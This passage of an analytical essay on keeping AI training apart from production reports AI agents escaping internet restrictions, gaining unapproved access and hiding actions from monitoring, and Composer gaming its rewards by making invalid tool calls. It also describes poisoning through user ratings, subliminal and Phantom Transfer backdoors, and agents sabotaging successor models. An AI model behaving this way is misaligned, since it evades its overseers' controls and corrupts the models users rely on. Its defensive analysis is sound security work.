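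In September, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions, this time during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to exchange messages with a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

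The gap also let outside text into training. According to Business Standard, the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, and the agent then sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from the agent's task, and four asked for ways to reach the web. The same kind of unapproved connection could also carry poisoned data into a training run. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, so nothing learned in the run should reach users through it.

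OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access, after teams of OpenAI's own agents had searched the new defences for flaws. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

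### The cases compared

| Case | Where it began | Open route | Model tampering | What reached production | What stopped it | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training | An intern's access | Interference with training confirmed; no altered release reported | Nothing, according to the company | Unclear; the company dismissed the intern | ByteDance |
| Ray, 2023–24 and 2025 | Exposed clusters | Internet access without a login | Possible | Attackers ran code on some production clusters | Takedowns only interrupted the 2025 campaign | The security company that found it |
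| LiteLLM, 2026 | Build pipeline | A compromised tool, then a public package | Possible | Malicious code, wherever users installed it | PyPI's quarantine | LiteLLM and outside organisations |
| Grok, 2025 | Production | A prompt change that avoided review | Shown, in the system prompt | The altered prompt | xAI reversed the change | xAI; users saw the effects |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's test systems | A shared service, then flaws at Hugging Face | Possible; no altered models found | Agents' code and some copied data | Hugging Face's response, then OpenAI's | Both companies |
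| OpenAI training run, 2026 | Training | A gap in network filtering | No tampering by an attacker reported | Nothing reported | Staff stopped the run | OpenAI |

Only the Grok case shows an altered part of a model artifact reaching users, and that alteration bypassed training. None of the cases shows an attacker moving tampered weights from training to production. They provide better evidence about how intruders get access than about how often a well-built hand-off between the two environments stops a bad model.

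### Whether attackers prefer developer software

In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security vendor Zentera Systems, says most active supply-chain incidents hit developer workflows and public package repositories. He considers altered weights a real threat but says they still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. One of his examples is the Phantom Raven campaign. AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so the attackers registered malicious packages under those names and waited for someone to install them.

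Lee gives no figures, and he has an interest in how companies see the threat because he is a security vendor who recommends dividing networks into isolated segments. But the public cases mostly fit his description. Attackers used Ray to get computing power and LiteLLM to get credentials. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that intruders in a 2024 breach of Hugging Face gained access to secrets that users had stored with their applications.

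An attack that looks like a malicious model may target the software around it. In 2026, someone uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI model to Hugging Face, with a description copied from the real one. Hive Security (2026) reports that the malware was in the script for loading the model, which downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers. The fake reached the top of the site's trending list and had more than 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The headline of CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) says that the malware reached 244,000 users, but the download count can't establish this, because one person or automated job may download a model several times and some users may never have run the script. Both accounts are secondhand, but they agree that the malicious code was in the loading script.

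Criminals have reason to prefer theft to corrupting a model because, as Banerjee and Aarne noted, theft pays better. Attacking a package also requires no knowledge of how to train a backdoor. These reasons apply less to a state that wants to influence a model's answers or to an insider with a grievance. Neither the ByteDance intern's interference with training nor the Grok incident, which involved political content, fits a pattern of theft for profit.

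### What the public record leaves out

A backdoor may also be missing from the record because nobody has found it. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's malicious versions within a few hours, whereas a model with a hidden trigger might work normally for years. Counts of known incidents therefore overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers compromised developer software 50 times and altered weights 10 times. If each software attack has a 40% chance of becoming public, about 20 will appear in the public record. If each weight attack has only a 2% chance, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the ten will appear. A reader of the record would probably see about 20 software attacks and no weight attacks, and might conclude that weight attacks don't happen.

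But if weight attacks became public 40% of the time too, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. So an empty record is informative only if victims usually discover the tampering. They are more likely to discover a crude change that ruins a model than a carefully planted backdoor. Lee's claim is well supported for known attacks by criminals and probably true of criminal attacks in general, but nobody can use it to estimate how many backdoors remain hidden.

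Successful containment may also go unreported, because a company that stops a tampered checkpoint before release gets no complaints from users and has little incentive to describe the lapse. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made its statement in October, after reports had circulated online. Without those reports, outsiders might never have learned of the sabotage, which the company said did not affect its products. Grok's users, by contrast, could see that something was wrong. The published cases may therefore make separation look less effective than it is, although undiscovered backdoors have the opposite effect.

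Early reports can also understate how much happened. In late July, Forlini reported that OpenAI had counted four affected accounts on four outside services. By October, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised agent activity as a result of reviewing what its models had done. The later figure covers more than the Hugging Face incident, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but they show how much more a company may find when it searches its records systematically.

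Companies also decide what outside investigators examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. Many key events took place that week, but agents first gained internet access in May and gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster on July 19. Readers depend more on OpenAI's own account for those two events.

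Even an honest company may have to correct its account as the evidence improves. Forlini found that Hugging Face had quietly updated its report to clarify that the agents had entered a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not failures in themselves, provided companies date them and explain what changed. Dates would also help outsiders tell an early assurance that nobody had found tampering from a later one based on a full check.

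After an intrusion, a company's assurance about model tampering would be most useful if it were specific. The company could publish how many model artifacts it compared with hashes recorded before the intrusion, how many it couldn't check, and whether the intruder could have changed the reference hashes. A statement of "no evidence of tampering" is much more informative when readers know how thoroughly the company looked.

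## How production data and models return to training

A company has to decide what its released model and users may send back to training, even if it can prove that nobody altered the model. Developers collect ratings and conversations to improve the next version, use existing models to write and grade training examples, and let AI agents work on training code. Someone who has tampered with production, or who just has an account, can try to use these routes to change the next model.

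| What returns | What developers use it for | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Rewarding answers that people like | Anyone with an account |
| Conversation logs | Realistic examples and tests | Users; anyone who controls a server or the log store |
| Model-written text and grades | Cheap training data | Anyone who has tampered with that model |
| Code from AI agents | Faster development | Anyone who has tampered with the agent or with the text it reads |

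### How one user's ratings can affect everyone

One user's ratings may be enough to plant a false claim in a model, even though users can only rate text that the model wrote and their votes are mixed with everyone else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests such an attack. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. The random choice matters because the attacker can't reward a statement the model never produces, and rewarding one it always produces would teach it little. After the developer trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the false claim to people who never saw the attacker's prompt.

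The team simulated the attack rather than targeting a live service. They built a feedback log of 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious, and used it to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. One false claim concerned the "wag", an animal the researchers had invented. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 65% afterwards. Its score on a test of general ability stayed at around 60%, so a developer checking only for lost ability would have seen nothing wrong.

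For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% when the log contained 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. As in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the malicious ones because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects.

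The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings, half of the log, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but a single user of a popular service is unlikely to supply half of its feedback.

Insecure code was easier to plant. With the standard 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's open-ended coding answers switched off a check that protects connections from interception. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model more likely to write something it already can than to teach it a new fact. If so, attackers would do better to reinforce a model's existing flaws than to introduce new ones, and the existing flaws would also look less suspicious in the log.

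The training method may matter too. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate likes and dislikes. With another method, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effects were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, but the effects with pairs look considerably weaker. They also note that commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't test.

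### Limiting, sampling and delaying feedback

Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the case for each one depends on how the attack works. The UK government tells developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It also recommends controls that make rapid poisoning harder, for example limits on access rates. Its code includes no suggested limit on how many ratings one person can contribute.

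Suppose an attacker needs 100 malicious ratings to reach the training data, as in the financial news experiment. If the developer trains on a random share q of all ratings, the attacker has to submit about 100 / q. A cap on ratings per account then determines how many accounts the attacker needs.

| Share of ratings used for training | Ratings the attacker must submit | Accounts needed with a cap of five ratings each |
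|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

An attacker could easily create 20 free accounts, but creating 2,000 accounts with payment details would take some effort and might attract attention. Random sampling helps only if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, because a random sample has about the same share as the full log.

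In this attack the prompt contains the false statement, so reviewers could also use a filter to reject ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. The filter would discard ratings from some legitimate requests to edit or summarise a document, and an attacker might evade it by asking for the statement indirectly. It would need to be tested to see how much protection it still offers.

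A delay gives staff time to discover a ratings campaign or a compromised server before its data enters training. The delay helps more when the problem is easier to notice. The following figures assume a constant chance of discovery each day.

| Holding period | Discovered in time, at 10% a day | Discovered in time, at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 10% | 1% |
| 14 days | 77% | 13% |
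| 90 days | More than 99.9% | 60% |

Holding data for two weeks before it returns to training is reasonable if the data might come from a clumsy attack, but it gives little protection against a backdoor that could stay hidden for years.

### Who can send weights to whom in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a coding model from the software company Cursor. The model produces a group of solutions to each problem before the system updates the weights.

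Producing attempted solutions is the same kind of work as answering users, so developers often give it to inference servers, machines set up to run a model efficiently. The trainer, a separate group of machines, updates the weights and sends the new version to the inference servers, which then produce the next attempts. In Composer 2's asynchronous training, the servers can keep working while the trainer calculates an update, so some attempts may come from slightly older weights.

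This loop can repeat many times in one training run, so nobody can hold an approval meeting before each transfer. The practical solution is to treat these inference servers as part of the training environment and require approval only when a finished model leaves it.

| Sender | Receiver | What it sends | What an intruder who controls the sender could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Training's inference servers | New weights | Change the model that makes the attempts |
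| Training's inference servers | Trainer | Attempts and scores | Push the next update in a chosen direction |
| Trainer | Checkpoint storage | Saved weights | Save a tampered checkpoint |
| Release process | Model registry | The approved artifact | Offer users a tampered model |
| Registry | Production servers | The approved artifact | Send a different file, if the servers don't check it |

An intruder on an inference server used for training could change the model without permission to write its weights. If the intruder submitted false attempts with high scores, the trainer would update the weights in response. The trainer could calculate how likely each attempt was under the weights that supposedly produced it, and reject the implausible ones. This check would catch crude forgeries, but not an intruder who let the model write its own attempts and altered only the scores.

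If a company lends idle production servers to training at night, the trainer needs permission to write weights to them. If the company forgets to remove this permission in the morning, unapproved weights could reach users without passing through the registry.

### Releases every five hours

Cursor also trains on the reactions of live users, which makes it impossible to keep the training and deployment servers apart. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published in March 2026. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor could release as many as 33 versions in a week.

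The company reports modest benefits. In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses were also 10.3% faster.

Cursor's tests look for significant regressions, so they should catch a version that has become worse at coding. They are less likely to catch a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. The UK government advises developers to repeat security testing after major updates, but a single five-hour update does not seem major. Over 90 days there could be 432, which together could change the model a great deal. A developer could deal with this by running full security tests every week and comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor.

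Errors in the rewards changed Composer's behavior in two unintended ways. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring revealed the second problem and that they corrected both reward rules.

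Nobody attacked Cursor in either case, but an attacker who understood the rewards might exploit a similar gap. For example, a group of users might consistently keep insecure edits and undo secure ones. The huge amount of data in each cycle probably limits what a few people can achieve. However, Hillel and colleagues found that extra ordinary ratings did little to weaken their attack, although they used a different training method and a much smaller model.

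A long delay would undermine this kind of training. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the model version they are updating, or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. If Cursor held its data for two weeks and kept releasing at full speed, the data would be about 67 versions old. To use fresher data, Cursor would have to release more slowly or allow less time for inspection.

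### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through apparently unrelated data, gives a tampered model another way to influence its successor. Cloud and colleagues named the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

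In the original experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. Transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example, failed. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. Two copies of one model start with the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can acquire the trait as a result.

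Later work mostly supports the condition but makes it less strict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the two models to have the same starting weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports weak transfer between small models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

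Tang and colleagues counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group. With the same base model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The models had about 160 million weights, so these figures may not apply to large ones. They suggest that a shared base makes transfer much stronger, even if transfer doesn't strictly require one. Pretraining a new base from scratch for the next release should weaken transfer considerably.

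Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this explanation but also found a much weaker effect when all the weights were trained. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trainable.

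Full training also transmitted the preference when given much more data. Feng and colleagues conclude that anything that keeps a model close to its starting point can strengthen the effect, including adapters, penalties on large changes and additional examples. A developer therefore shouldn't expect gentle fine-tuning on a large dataset to protect a model.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transmitted a backdoor, which is more useful to an attacker than a harmless preference such as a fondness for cats. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The student models received only number sequences from the teachers, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names.

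This setup favoured the attacker. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which contain much more information than the numbers themselves. Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 50 times as much data, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The researchers don't claim to have shown that such transfer matters in commercial training.

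The effect was larger for cheating. Student models whose teacher hacked a chess program tried to hack it in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent learned its teacher's unsafe preference from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filtering. Developers commonly use such records to train smaller, cheaper agents.

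### What Phantom Transfer found about filtering

Developers rarely train models on random numbers, so an attack through ordinary answers is more worrying. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to that subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, with mundane entries such as a temperature conversion.

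Students trained on these answers still acquired the preference, even when a model from a different family had written the answers. Answers from Google's Gemma 3, for example, affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After training on the Catholicism dataset, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers. Students trained on clean data almost never did.

None of the 11 defences the team tried stopped the attack consistently. The word-frequency filters and language model judges, including one that was told how the attack worked, caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. Having another model rewrite every answer worked somewhat better, reducing the rate for Catholicism from 64% to 44% and for a dataset favouring Stalin from 33% to 8%.

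Unlike the ratings attack, Phantom Transfer depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Developers should therefore be able to weaken the attack by adding clean data from other sources. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, which would be an extreme case for an outside attacker.

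Draganov and colleagues also built a version of the attack that made the model favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Half of its dataset was clean, and the attack still worked after the dataset was filtered and rewritten. Direct questions about the model's preferences had raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. They were much less successful at detecting the version with a trigger.

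The attack may be easier to detect than these results suggest. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. The two findings are compatible if the traces are clear across a whole dataset but too faint in any one answer to justify removing it. A reviewer might then be able to reject the whole dataset even if filtering individual answers couldn't remove the preference.

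### A tampered model that trains its successor

If a developer uses a tampered production model to write most of the training examples for the next version, the model could automatically poison a large share of the data, which would be hard for an outsider to do. If both versions share the same base model, subliminal learning could also occur, and the data may contain nothing that a filter would recognise.

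Training on text written by people can still be unsafe, because models also choose which examples to keep and which answers to reward. Feng and colleagues studied logit-linear selection, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference selects pairs of answers from an existing dataset. Students trained on the selected pairs often acquired the preference, although the teacher hadn't written any of them. A developer should therefore record which model filtered or graded each example, as well as which model wrote it.

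The effect may weaken over several generations. In the French backdoor experiment, the students retained about a quarter of their teachers' rate. If each generation retained the same fraction, the rate would fall from 95.5% to 23.5%, then to about 6% and 1.4%. This is only an illustration, because nobody in that experiment trained a second generation. A trait could still persist if it earned high ratings or if each new model graded its successor's answers.

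Developers can reduce the risk by running the teacher from the signed release on a machine in the training environment, instead of collecting output from a production server. If an intruder has altered the model in the production server's memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, the change may affect a successor trained on that server's output. A fresh copy loaded from the signed release won't include that change. This precaution won't help if the signed release already contains a backdoor.

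Using a teacher from a different model family should make the number-sequence effect much weaker, but Phantom Transfer worked across families. Mixing several unrelated teachers is probably more useful, because each one then controls a smaller share of the data. Using several teachers costs more, and a supplier's model could itself have been tampered with.

Reusing a model's output in training makes recovery harder. If the developer discovers a backdoor in version 5, it has to consider every later version that learned from version 5's text, selections or grades. Replacing the served model with version 4 would protect users, but version 6 might already be learning from version 5's output.

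### AI agents with access to training systems

Released models also return to training as coding agents. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. They also cite major technology companies that put AI's share of new code at 25% to 30%. One engineer's experience doesn't show how much a whole laboratory uses AI, and none of these figures measure what the agents could access. But an agent that writes and tests training code usually needs to read that code and run programs on the developer's machines.

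A tampered agent could therefore help build its successor. It might add a flaw to the data filter or alter a test so that the next model passes. Like Thompson's compiler, the new model could then do the same for the one after it. Current agents may not be capable of planning this, but a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which only runs a script, wouldn't require the agent to plan.

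The damage depends on the agent's permissions, and small differences between them matter a great deal.

| Permission | What a tampered agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Read training code | Learn how the filters and tests work |
| Propose code changes | Insert a flaw that a reviewer might miss |
| Approve code changes | Alter training without a reviewer |
| Start training jobs | Use whatever rights those jobs have |
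| Edit datasets, filters or grading rules | Shape the successor's behaviour |
| Write to checkpoint storage | Replace the model in training |
| Write to the registry or sign releases | Give users a tampered model |

Permission to propose changes is the least dangerous write permission, because someone else can still refuse them. It becomes much more dangerous when the same agent can also approve changes. Letting an agent edit both the training data and the tests is also a poor idea, since it could plant a behaviour and remove the test that would find it.

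The UK government says developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and should assess the risks of each permission. In practice, an agent often works through an engineer's login and has all of the engineer's permissions. A separate account for each agent would let the developer restrict the agent, see what it changed, and shut it off without locking out the engineer.

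These limits also need to cover indirect access. An agent that doesn't have permission to write checkpoints might be able to start a job that does. OpenAI's agents reached outside systems through a service for installing software, so a list of an agent's own permissions may not show everything it can reach.

### One-way and inspected return flows

The simplest policy is to send approved models to production and let nothing return to training. Ratings, logs and live model output stay in production, and agents running there have no access to training. An intruder in production would then have no approved route for influencing the next model.

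A less strict policy allows data to return after a delay and an inspection. Production writes ratings and conversations to a holding area that training can't read. Software limits how much each user account can contribute and takes a sample for reviewers to examine. An account that belongs to neither environment then copies the approved data into training, and production never receives a credential for the training environment.

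| | Strict one-way flow | Delayed, inspected return |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user ratings | Blocked | Fewer get through; untested |
| Hidden traits in live model output | Blocked | Filters may miss them |
| Intruder on a production server | No approved route to training | Can alter data, but can't log in to training |
| Backdoor already in the signed release | Can return if training uses that model as a teacher or an agent | The same, and also through live output |
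| Learning from users | Only through separate studies or paid testers | Days or weeks late |
| Updates every few hours | Not possible with live data | Not practical with a useful delay |

The strict policy doesn't block every route back into training. Users post model-written text on the public web, where the developer may collect it for pretraining. The policy also doesn't stop engineers from loading the released model in the training environment to write examples or code.

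For a model that advises on medicine or writes code for other companies, the benefits Cursor reports seem too small to justify releasing an updated model every five hours with only automated tests. Returning ratings and conversations to training after a delay is a better compromise, since developers can cap, sample and reject them. But production accounts shouldn't have permission to change weights, training code or tests under either policy, because anyone with that permission can bypass the inspection.
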